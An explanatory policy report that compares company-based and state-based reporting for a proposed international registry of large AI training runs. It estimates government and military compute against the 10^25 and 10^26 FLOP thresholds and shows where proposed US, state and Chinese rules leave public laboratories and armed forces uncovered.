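# Would an international registry of AI training runs cover governments and militaries? Company reporting and state reporting compared

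## What is the difference between reporting by companies and reporting by states?

An international registry of AI training runs would be a record, kept by an international body, of the largest computations used to build AI models. Proposals differ on who would file the reports. Under company reporting, the firms that train models file directly with the registry. Under state reporting, each government files for all large-scale training under its jurisdiction or control, including any it does itself.

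Suppose that a national laboratory and a company each train a model of the same size over the same two months. The laboratory uses 50,000 AI chips in a government computing centre, and the company rents 50,000 chips. If the rules require only companies to report, the company must report its training run, but nobody has to report the laboratory's, because no company trained that model. The registry would then list only one of the two models.

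No such registry exists yet, although calls for international oversight multiplied in late 2026. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable models and a possible oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). In October, about 400 researchers asked for an international body to enforce safety standards (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

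### How to measure a training run

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially updates one. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, chips repeatedly pass examples through the model, compare its output with the desired output, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is a later, usually smaller round of training on specialised material, which only some rules count.

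The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (short for floating-point operations). Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, gives a way to work out the total from the hardware:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

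If the laboratory's 50,000 chips are Nvidia H100s, each can perform about 10^15 operations a second at peak in a number format common in training. Real runs fall well short of the peak because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts large runs at around 30 to 50 percent of peak. At 40 percent, a sixty-day run (about 5.2 million seconds) uses roughly 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. The same calculation for ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020, gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, about 13,000 times less.

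A total of 1.04 × 10^26 is just above 10^26, a common legal threshold. If the same chips ran at 35 percent of peak for the same sixty days, the total would be about 0.91 × 10^26, which is below it. A registry would therefore need a fixed method of calculation. Otherwise, a filer near the threshold could choose assumptions that put its total below the threshold.

Developers can count a training run's operations directly instead of guessing. For most language models, the total is about six times the number of parameters times the amount of training data, two numbers that developers know and outsiders often don't. Epoch AI places its figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, among its "speculative" estimates, which could be off by a factor of about 31 in either direction. Outsiders would have even less information about a classified government run than about a famous commercial product like GPT-4.

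Regulators use computation as a stand-in for risk. Governments would rather regulate by what a model can do, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that capabilities often become clear only after training, or even after release. Computation also leaves physical traces. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, notes that large-scale training needs big clusters of chips, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, and that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. All of this applies whether a company or an army owns the cluster.

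A reporting threshold is the amount of computation above which a run must appear in the registry. It might be close to the thresholds in existing domestic rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the now-defunct US Executive Order 14110 required reports above 10^26 FLOP, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). California's SB 53 also uses 10^26, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026).

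The compute threshold for reporting affects how much government training would be covered. Five thousand H100s running for ninety days at 40 percent of peak produce about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but far below the American one. Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and the trend at the time of that analysis implied around 30 such models by the start of 2027. By May 2026 the largest data centre had the computing power of about 760,000 H100s, by Epoch AI's count. A single run using all of that power would pass 10^26 FLOP in about four days.

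A threshold of this kind also doesn't cover how models are used. *Beyond Training* found that every regime it compared imposes duties on training but none on inference, the running of a finished model. A defence ministry that buys a model and runs it on a vast scale would have no training run to declare.

### What a registry would record, and why states want one

The most detailed designs so far are for national registries. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, proposed that developers confidentially disclose to their own government the size, training methods, training data and known capabilities of their largest models. Using an unregistered large model would then be unlawful. Government bodies would keep the registry and, as customers, would have to check that a model is on it. The developers the proposal discusses are technology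 companies.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each registry entry identify the developer and give the model's size in parameters, the computation used in training and retraining, the type and origin of the data, the general kind of hardware, the security measures around the model and the results of any tests. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. An international registry could collect much the same information, or just who ran the training, where and when, and how many FLOP it used.

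McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register models before public deployment. A military model may never be publicly deployed, in which case its developer would never have to register it. A registry of training runs avoids this problem if it requires notice before the run starts.

A registry would give states early warning of new AI systems. Until recently, Belfield observes, governments learned of a new frontier model when its developer announced it or chose to tell them beforehand. The most capable systems take months to train, so notice at the start would give governments some time to prepare. A registry would also help them enforce a cap on large runs, or a testing requirement for them, because they must first know which runs are large.

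Of the three purposes, reassurance suffers most from a gap around governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may refuse to restrain their own AI development if they cannot trust rivals to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. A state worried about a rival's military programme will take little comfort from a complete list of that rival's chatbots. Civilian and military work are also hard to separate. Guterres told the Security Council in November that the line between civilian and military uses of technology is blurring, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

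### From the data centre to the registry

Under company reporting, the firm with the 50,000 rented chips would first estimate the size of its planned run. Because the run is above the threshold, the firm would notify the international registry. The cloud provider that owns the data centre would confirm that the notice exists before giving the firm access to the chips, a check that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes as technologically feasible. The registry would record the run, and the firm would correct the record if the final total differed from the plan.

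Under company reporting, the legal duty to report falls on the company. Treaties bind states and seldom bind private firms directly, so in practice the duty would come from a law that each participating country passes. Governments could reinforce that law by controlling access to chips. Belfield suggests that they let only compliant companies accumulate chips in large numbers. The state's own obligation is to pass the law and enforce it. A ministry that trains a model is not a company, so it would not have to report to the registry unless the law named it.

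Under state reporting, the cloud provider and its customer send the figures from the same data centre to a national authority, the office that collects such information inside the country. The national laboratory and, in principle, the defence ministry also send their figures there. The authority checks and combines them, and the government submits a declaration to the registry.

Under state reporting, the treaty binds the state itself, while domestic law or an internal order binds whoever supplies the figures. The state's jurisdiction would normally cover a foreign firm's run on its territory, and its control would cover a run by its armed forces on rented chips abroad. If the laboratory's run is missing from the declaration, the state has breached its duty, even if every company in the country reported faithfully.

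Many designs mix the two. Belfield proposes that companies notify their own government before a frontier run, and that an international agency then harmonise and monitor the national systems. He contrasts an agency that monitors firms and facilities, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, with one that certifies whole jurisdictions, as the civil aviation body does, and calls the difference a spectrum. For government runs, what the state must include in a report matters more than how many offices the report passes through. A government that only forwards companies' notices is still operating company reporting, because state reporting requires it to add its own runs.

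That makes omissions a breach but does not make them easier to detect. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking that declarations are correct from checking that they are complete, meaning that nobody has left out a large cluster or a large use of one. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing rules provide an independent technical means of confirming that reported computation is accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run. State reporting has a further weakness because the government writing the declaration may itself have something to hide.

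### Four ways a government can be behind a run

Governments can train AI models themselves, or they can fund, direct or take over training done by others. Company reporting and state reporting handle these situations differently. The four hypothetical cases below cover most of them.

In Case A, the public laboratory from the opening example trains a model on a government supercomputer. The developer and the owner of the chips are both public bodies, so there is no company to file a report and no cloud provider to ask whether anyone has filed one.

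Case B is a contractor that trains a military version of its commercial model on classified data. There is clearly a company that could report, and it has probably reported the original model, but the military version is harder to cover. If the original took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the additional training took 10^25, the military version exceeds a 10^26 threshold only if the two amounts are added together. Secrecy rules may also forbid the contractor to describe the data, or even mention the project, to an international body.

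Case C is a company that the state owns or directs. Formally, it is an ordinary firm and would report like one. But the government responsible for enforcing the duty to report also owns or directs the company, and it may prefer that certain runs go unreported. A registry might receive a punctual, accurate report on the company's consumer products and nothing on the rest of its work.

Case D is a nationalised project, in which the government owns or runs the development of advanced AI, or has taken it over from private developers. The engineers and data centre may be the same as the year before, when a company was filing reports, but the developer is now the state. If a country moved all its largest training runs into such a project, a registry that relied only on company reports could stop covering all of them at once, without anyone having broken a reporting rule.

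## How much large-scale AI training do governments and militaries do?

Companies do most of the world's large-scale AI training. Among the government projects with enough published detail for an estimate, none appears to have passed 10^26 FLOP, the usual American threshold. Some have come fairly close to the European threshold of 10^25. However, several governments own or are building supercomputers that could pass 10^26 FLOP within weeks or months if the operators used the whole machine to train a single model.

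### Who owns the computing power

Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of global AI computing capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with about 28,000 chips. By March 2025 it was Colossus, a machine with 200,000 chips owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the hardware cost of Colossus at about $7 billion. The most expensive government machines cost about $600 million each.

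Governments kept buying computers throughout this period. By Epoch AI's count, the total computing power of public clusters grew 1.8 times a year, or about 34 times over six years. The public share shrank only because private clusters grew faster, at 2.7 times a year. For a registry with a fixed threshold, the absolute amount matters more than the share, because a government with 34 times as much computing power can reach 10^26 FLOP in 1/34 of the time.

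These figures come from a dataset of about 500 machines that Pilz and colleagues assembled from public sources. They ran Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" in consecutive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025, and used a language model to pull names and chip counts from the results. The searches returned more than 20,000 websites and about 2,500 possible machines, which the team checked by hand. They added machines from the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers, and from records of well-known AI models. A machine needed at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading machine of its day to be included.

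The dataset covers an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage varies widely by owner: it includes about 43 percent of Meta's chips and none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues think it covers government machines much better than industrial ones, because governments tend to publicise their projects. If so, the true private share was higher than 80 percent.

That reasoning works better for civilian laboratories, which issue press releases when they open a new machine, than for intelligence agencies and armed forces. A dataset built on announcements, news articles and voluntary rankings would miss a classified cluster unless somebody had disclosed it. Some owners have also become more secretive. China stopped submitting machines to the Top500 in 2022, after the US had sanctioned several of its national supercomputing centres.

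The 80 percent figure also describes who owns the machines, not who trains models on them. The "public" category includes universities as well as government bodies. A government can train models on chips rented from a cloud company, while national laboratories use much of their own capacity for physics simulations and other work that produces no AI model.

Epoch AI has since replaced this dataset with one that uses satellite images and building permits. By September 2026, the new dataset covered about 44 percent of global AI computing power across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Satellites are good at finding new campuses with their own power plants but would have more trouble finding a cluster installed inside an existing military building.

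More recent ownership figures show even greater concentration. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Governments own only part of the other 29 percent, which also includes smaller cloud companies, AI developers and Chinese firms. The US national laboratories are counted in a residual category. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, made about 15 percent of its 2025 AI sales to "sovereign AI" projects, its term for projects supported by governments outside the United States. But Epoch AI notes that companies appear to own most of these projects too.

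A government could carry out a large training run with a small share of the world's AI chips. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. One percent of that is 200,000 H100s, which would pass 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks running at 40 percent of peak performance. An error of one percentage point in the ownership figures could therefore conceal a frontier-scale military programme. The data contain no sign of such a programme, but they could not rule one out.

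### What the US national laboratories train

The US government's flagship civilian AI programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the programme, which connects the department's 17 national laboratories, their supercomputers and their scientific data. It is meant to double the productivity and influence of American research within ten years. According to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026), the programme had $5 billion in backing by July 2026. Teams from the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, help to build the Genesis platform.

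Much of this work is inference, which uses AI models without training any and so creates no training run to report. For example, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, a fact sheet from April 2026, describes software agents that form hypotheses, run simulations and carry out experiments, all built on the best reasoning models from US companies.

The same team delivers frontier models that it has "tuned" for the department and the NNSA. This is fine-tuning, and the runs can be very small. Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens (pieces of text, each about three quarters of an English word). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run would use 6 × 200 billion × 10 billion, or 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than 1/8,000 of 10^26. To reach 10^26 FLOP, the laboratory would have to fine-tune the model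 on about 83 trillion tokens, which is more text than developers have typically used to train a whole model.

Reinforcement learning makes this less certain. With this method, a model attempts tasks, software or people grade the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to favour the successful ones. The model generates most of the training material itself, so the size of the document collection no longer limits the amount of computation. A nuclear weapons laboratory with good simulators could, in principle, train a model this way for months.

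The laboratories also train their own models, many of them specialised, such as models that predict how a material will behave or that stand in for a slow physics simulation. The most prominent general project is Genesis-Science-1, a language model for scientific research whose parameters the department plans to release to the public. It is developing the model with Arcee, an American company that builds such open-weight models from start to finish. The programme was still collecting data in late summer 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) asked the first selected contributors to deliver data for the main training stage by 28 August and for later stages by 14 September, with further rounds about every three months.

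The department's launch announcement doesn't give the size of Genesis-Science-1, but Arcee's earlier work gives a rough idea. Its biggest model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters and uses only some of them for each token. If Genesis-Science-1 were the same size, used all its parameters for each token and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, training would take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If it used a tenth of its parameters for each token, training would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. On these assumptions, the model might cross the European threshold but would remain well below the American one.

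Research grants under the Genesis Mission are too small to pay for a frontier run. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 69 million hours of H100 time at 40 percent of peak throughput, and would cost roughly $140 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Slides from the Department of Energy put the larger grants in the programme's 2026 call at $6 million to $15 million over three years. A team that spent the full $15 million on H100 time could buy only about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A very large public run would therefore need a direct allocation of time on one of the department's own machines.

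### How quickly government machines could reach the threshold

The US Department of Energy is adding two AI supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, in partnership with Nvidia and Oracle. Solstice will have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and Equinox will have 10,000, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* and Argonne's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*.

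Estimates in Epoch AI's dataset imply that one Blackwell chip performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at peak, in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40 percent utilisation, Solstice would deliver:

100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 10^20 FLOP per second

At that rate, Solstice would take about 12 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. Equinox, which has a tenth as many chips, would take about 116 days. Solstice would pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours, and Equinox would pass it in about 12 days.

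Neither machine appears to be in service yet. The department expected Equinox to arrive in 2026. But *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) describes a different machine, Lux at Oak Ridge, which opened in November 2026, as the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live.

The US government already has one machine that could pass 10^26 FLOP in a reasonable time. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, supports the nuclear weapons programme. It has about 22 percent of the performance of xAI's Colossus, according to Pilz and colleagues. It would need about 66 days, again assuming 40 percent utilisation. The table compares these machines with Colossus and with Sunway OceanLight, a Chinese supercomputer that led the world in AI performance in 2021.

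| Machine | Status | Peak FLOP per second (16-bit) | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunway OceanLight (China) | Operating | 6.0 × 10^18 | 49 days | 486 days |
| Equinox (US) | Due in 2026 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 12 days | 116 days |
| El Capitan (US) | Operating | 4.4 × 10^19 | 7 days | 66 days |
| Solstice (US) | Planned | 2.5 × 10^20 | 28 hours | 12 days |
| Colossus (xAI, as of March 2025) | Operating | 2.0 × 10^20 | 35 hours | 15 days |

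These times are optimistic, because supercomputers designed for physics may achieve much less than 40 percent of their peak when they train a language model, especially OceanLight, whose processors are mainly general-purpose. National laboratories also divide their machines among many research projects, so a 66-day run on all of El Capitan would suspend most of its other work. A government could order that in an emergency, but this would be unusual and many scientists would notice.

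Public machines also remain small beside the largest private ones. Solstice would equal about 250,000 H100s. OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and Colossus 2, xAI's newer site, equals nearly 1.5 million by Epoch AI's count. A Department of Energy presentation puts the combined speed of the department's supercomputers at more than 4 × 10^21 operations a second, on about 230 megawatts of power. The presentation does not specify which low-precision arithmetic this speed refers to, and the speed is too high for that amount of power if the department counted operations in the formats most developers use for training. Power is therefore the better comparison, and Colossus 2 alone draws more than five times as much.

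In July 2026 the NNSA set out plans for two more government supercomputers, Mission and Vision, at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Both will use Nvidia's next generation of chips. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build them, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026).

### What the Pentagon buys and what it may train

The US military gets its most capable AI models from companies, which have already paid to develop them with private investment. In 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop prototypes for national-security work. At the price assumed above, $200 million would pay for one training run of 10^26 FLOP with some money left over. But $200 million is the maximum, and the agreements also cover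 engineering and deployment. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, about 250 times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement.

Most of the resulting activity involves using models rather than training them. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to a government version of Google's Gemini, and it later added models from other companies. Staff can use such a platform to summarise reports or analyse images. It can also search military documents and add relevant passages to a user's question, which makes the answers more specific without changing the model.

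Companies also adapt models for defence customers before delivering them. In June 2025, for example, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models it had built for US national-security agencies. Such models may refuse fewer requests involving classified material or understand intelligence documents better. Most of the computation goes into the original commercial model, which its developer would normally have trained first for the open market.

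In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported a plan that would bring more of the training inside the military. AI companies would train copies of their models on classified data, in secure data centres that the government has approved for such work. Until then, military users had mostly been limited to showing a model classified documents while using it. Training on the documents would store some of their contents in the model's parameters, making the model itself sensitive.

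The computation this would take depends on the amount of data. Training on 10 billion tokens of intelligence reports would be a small run, as in the laboratory example above. Much larger archives of satellite images, drone video and intercepted communications could supply trillions of tokens. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on about 8 trillion tokens would pass 10^25 FLOP. A military version could therefore cross the European threshold on its own, but would probably cross the American one only if the original training also counted, as in Case B.

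Armed forces train many models from scratch, such as those that recognise vehicles in aerial footage or help a drone navigate. These models may be among the most dangerous military uses of AI, but they are generally far smaller than language models and fall below any threshold now in use. A registry of large training runs would therefore not list them, whether companies or states did the reporting.

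### China's state-backed laboratories and its army

China is harder to assess, partly because the boundary between state and company is less clear. Chinese sites, counting all owners, accounted for about 15 percent of the AI supercomputer performance in the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, compared with 75 percent for the United States. Epoch AI also warns that "China" in its newer chip data means chips sold to companies based there, not chips owned by the government. The largest Chinese site that Epoch AI has recently examined belongs to Huawei, a private company with close government ties. Its capacity is roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of that of Colossus 2.

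Several publicly funded laboratories train language models. The best known are the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory released Intern-S1, a model for scientific work, which it built by training an existing Alibaba model on a further 5 trillion tokens. Intern-S1 uses about 28 billion parameters for each token, so this training took around 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding an estimate for Alibaba's original training brings the total to between 5 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold.

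The laboratory's approach resembles that of its American counterparts, in that a company paid for most of the computation and a public body adapted the result. The Chinese government's strategy may encourage this. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to practical use and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with the full range of human abilities. A government with that priority has less reason to run a very large training project of its own. But priorities can change quickly, and a secret project might not be visible in public policy.

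China's military buys AI from a wide range of suppliers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. The winners included many private companies and universities, as well as the traditional state-owned defence firms. In October 2025, Reuters reported that a dozen military tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. An army unit can run or fine-tune such a model on its own computers without DeepSeek necessarily knowing.

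The tenders show what the army wants to buy but seldom reveal how much computation it uses. DeepSeek's V3 model, from late 2024, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, by the same six-operations rule. A military copy would cross 10^25 FLOP only if the army added about twice as much computation as DeepSeek had used. It is unknown whether any unit has done so. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without better information about the customers of cloud providers. It expresses hope that Washington has a credible secret estimate.

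### State-funded models in the Gulf, Europe and Asia

Outside the United States and China, the largest documented training run by public institutions is probably the one for Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model that two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens using a public supercomputer, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or almost two thirds of the European threshold. No company trained the model, so Apertus is a real, peaceful example of the public laboratory in Case A.

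European governments are paying for bigger machines as well. In September 2026 EuroHPC, the public body that buys supercomputers for the EU and its partner countries, chose the French company Bull to lead a €387 million contract for an AI supercomputer called Lumi-AI. It was Bull's first major deal since the French government renationalised the company (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). Universities, companies and public agencies might all train models on the machine.

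In the United Arab Emirates, the government-funded Technology Innovation Institute develops the Falcon series of language models. The largest version of Falcon-H1, released in May 2025, has 34 billion parameters and was trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Data centres planned in the region could support far larger training runs. Epoch AI's dataset lists a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build and operate with US companies, and a campus of up to 500 megawatts for Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Epoch AI classes both as joint public and private projects.

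The first phase of Humain's campus alone would have 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If each performs at least 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, the cluster could pass 10^26 FLOP in about 64 days. The same dataset includes a one-gigawatt campus in France with French and Emirati investment and up to 500,000 chips. The French company Mistral is its expected user. These entries date from 2025 and describe plans, some of which run to 2030, so the final sizes could be quite different.

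Governments elsewhere in Asia have mostly supported national companies. In August 2025, South Korea selected five company-led teams to develop national AI models with public help, including access to chips and data. India promised the start-up Sarvam 4,096 H100s for six months to build a national language model. A single training run using all of those chips for the full six months at 40 percent of peak could have reached about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold and about a quarter of the American one.

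## Which government runs would a registry fed only by companies miss?

A registry fed only by companies would miss training that a government does itself, as in Case A, where a public laboratory trains a model on its own supercomputer. It would probably also miss some classified training by contractors (Case B), because secrecy rules can forbid them to report it. State-owned companies (Case C) would have to report like any other firm, but the state might keep particular runs out of the registry.

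Which government training runs the registry would miss depends on how its rules define who must report. Several governments have written or proposed such definitions for their own countries, and an international registry built on company reports would probably borrow from them.

### The US proposal of 2024

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed something close to a national register of training runs. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have required every "covered U.S. person" to tell the department about any training run above 10^26 FLOP. Filers would have reported every quarter and included runs planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent them questions about the training, the security of the model's parameters and the results of safety tests, with 30 days to answer.

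The proposal defined companies to include non-profit bodies, such as academic institutions and research centres. A covered US person could be a citizen, a permanent resident, anyone located in the country, or any entity organised under US law. The definitions contained no exception for military work.

This might have been enough to cover many of the US national laboratories. Contractors, some of them companies and some universities, run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 laboratories. UChicago Argonne, LLC, an entity organised under US law, runs Argonne, which will house the Solstice supercomputer. On a literal reading, that operator would have had to report a large run on Solstice even though it was doing the government's work.

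The definitions don't mention federal agencies, so they don't clearly cover an army research office or an intelligence agency. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and described all of them as well-resourced technology companies. It also relied on the Defense Production Act. The president can use that law to collect information about whether American industry can support national defence, but doesn't need it to find out what federal agencies are doing.

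The proposal also covered anyone who acquired or owned a computing cluster with fast internal networking and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. Solstice, at about 2.5 × 10^20, would have exceeded this threshold, but the nuclear weapons programme's El Capitan would have been below it, even though it could pass 10^26 FLOP in about two months.

The Commerce Department could not have forwarded the information it collected directly to an international body. According to the Federal Register notice, the Defense Production Act forbids disclosing such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. The ban would have covered ordinary commercial runs as well as military ones. A treaty that relied on such reports would therefore have needed a new law or a presidential decision before any American entry could reach the registry.

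The rule never took effect. It rested on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on a different kind of rule, under which developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. A framework explains how a company manages risk, but a registry would also need information on which runs the company has under way.

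### The FRONTIER Act and laboratories without sales

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, on 23 July 2026 (Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight*, 2026). The House sent it to committee the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. A "large" frontier developer must also have had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Most of the heavier duties start at this level, including publishing a safety framework, undergoing an annual outside audit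 and registering with the government. Developers in a higher tier, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must hire a licensed organisation to assess their safety measures continuously.

The revenue test works badly for public bodies, because a large frontier developer must pass both that test and a spending test. A public laboratory that spends $4 billion on AI over three years but sells nothing would not count, although a company that spends $1.2 billion over the same period and earns $60 million from customers would. A rich start-up that has no product yet would not count either.

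A contractor that runs a national laboratory is harder to classify, because the government pays it and the bill doesn't define "gross revenues". Even if those payments count as revenue, the laboratory might not spend enough to meet the spending threshold. A laboratory that bought a $600 million supercomputer and spent another $100 million a year on AI would spend $900 million in three years, just below the threshold.

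Registration under the bill also covers only basic company details. Each year, a large developer must file a statement with its name, addresses, main owners and contact details, and the Commerce Department would publish a list of the developers that had filed. The statement doesn't include the size, date or location of any training run, so an international registry that copied the list would show which companies train large models, but not how many models they train or when.

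Developers outside the "large" category have lighter duties. They must publish a report when they deploy a model, and the bill defines deploying as making the model available in commerce to a third party. A laboratory that keeps a model for its own scientists would therefore not have to publish a report. Its main remaining duty would be to report serious incidents, such as theft of the model's parameters or loss of control over it, generally within 72 hours.

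A federal agency might not have even that duty. The bill doesn't define "entity", and it covers only models that someone makes available or uses in interstate or foreign commerce. An agency that trains a model for its own classified network could argue that it isn't an "entity" and that its model isn't covered. American courts are also reluctant to let anyone fine the federal government without clear permission from Congress, as in *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), a Supreme Court case about pollution penalties. The Clean Water Act explicitly requires federal departments and agencies to follow pollution rules in the same way as private organisations, but the FRONTIER Act has no such clause for agencies that train AI.

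The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so a company's safety framework need not treat lawful military use of its model as a catastrophic risk. This exclusion is narrower than an exemption for government developers. The company is still a frontier developer and must register if it is large enough.

### Newer bills in Congress

By early December 2026, two more proposals and a revised FRONTIER Act were before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden many. Trahan leads the revised bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

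Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Release is a good point at which to check companies because a commercial model can't earn much before then. But a military model may never be released outside the ministry that uses it, so a check at release could miss it.

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would go further and put government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Hashim and colleagues, the evaluators would test models before internal use and again before release. That could let the government see a contractor's military model during development. But an evaluator at a company would not see a model that a weapons laboratory trained on its own machine.

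The available descriptions of these bills focus on industry. Hashim and colleagues don't mention any duty on federal agencies that train their own models. The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI outline, published by Sara Jacobs's office as *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), doesn't mention one either. It refers to "frontier labs" and the companies building the most powerful systems. Whether a federal developer has to comply will depend on the bills' definitions, which Congress could still change.

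### State laws and China's filing rules

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, a model for parts of the FRONTIER Act, also excludes lawful federal activity. It applies to any "person" who trains a model above 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes that brought it closer to SB 53. An earlier version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, exempted accredited universities doing academic research.

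Federal laboratories are another gap in these laws, because a state generally can't regulate what the federal government does there. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), the Supreme Court explained that this protection also covers a federally owned facility run by a private contractor, unless Congress clearly allows the state to regulate it. California can therefore require OpenAI to publish a safety framework, but it probably can't require one from the contractor that runs El Capitan, the supercomputer at Livermore, California, for the nuclear weapons programme.

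China's rules depend on the service a model provides and set no compute threshold. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, providers whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. The measures exclude companies, universities and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

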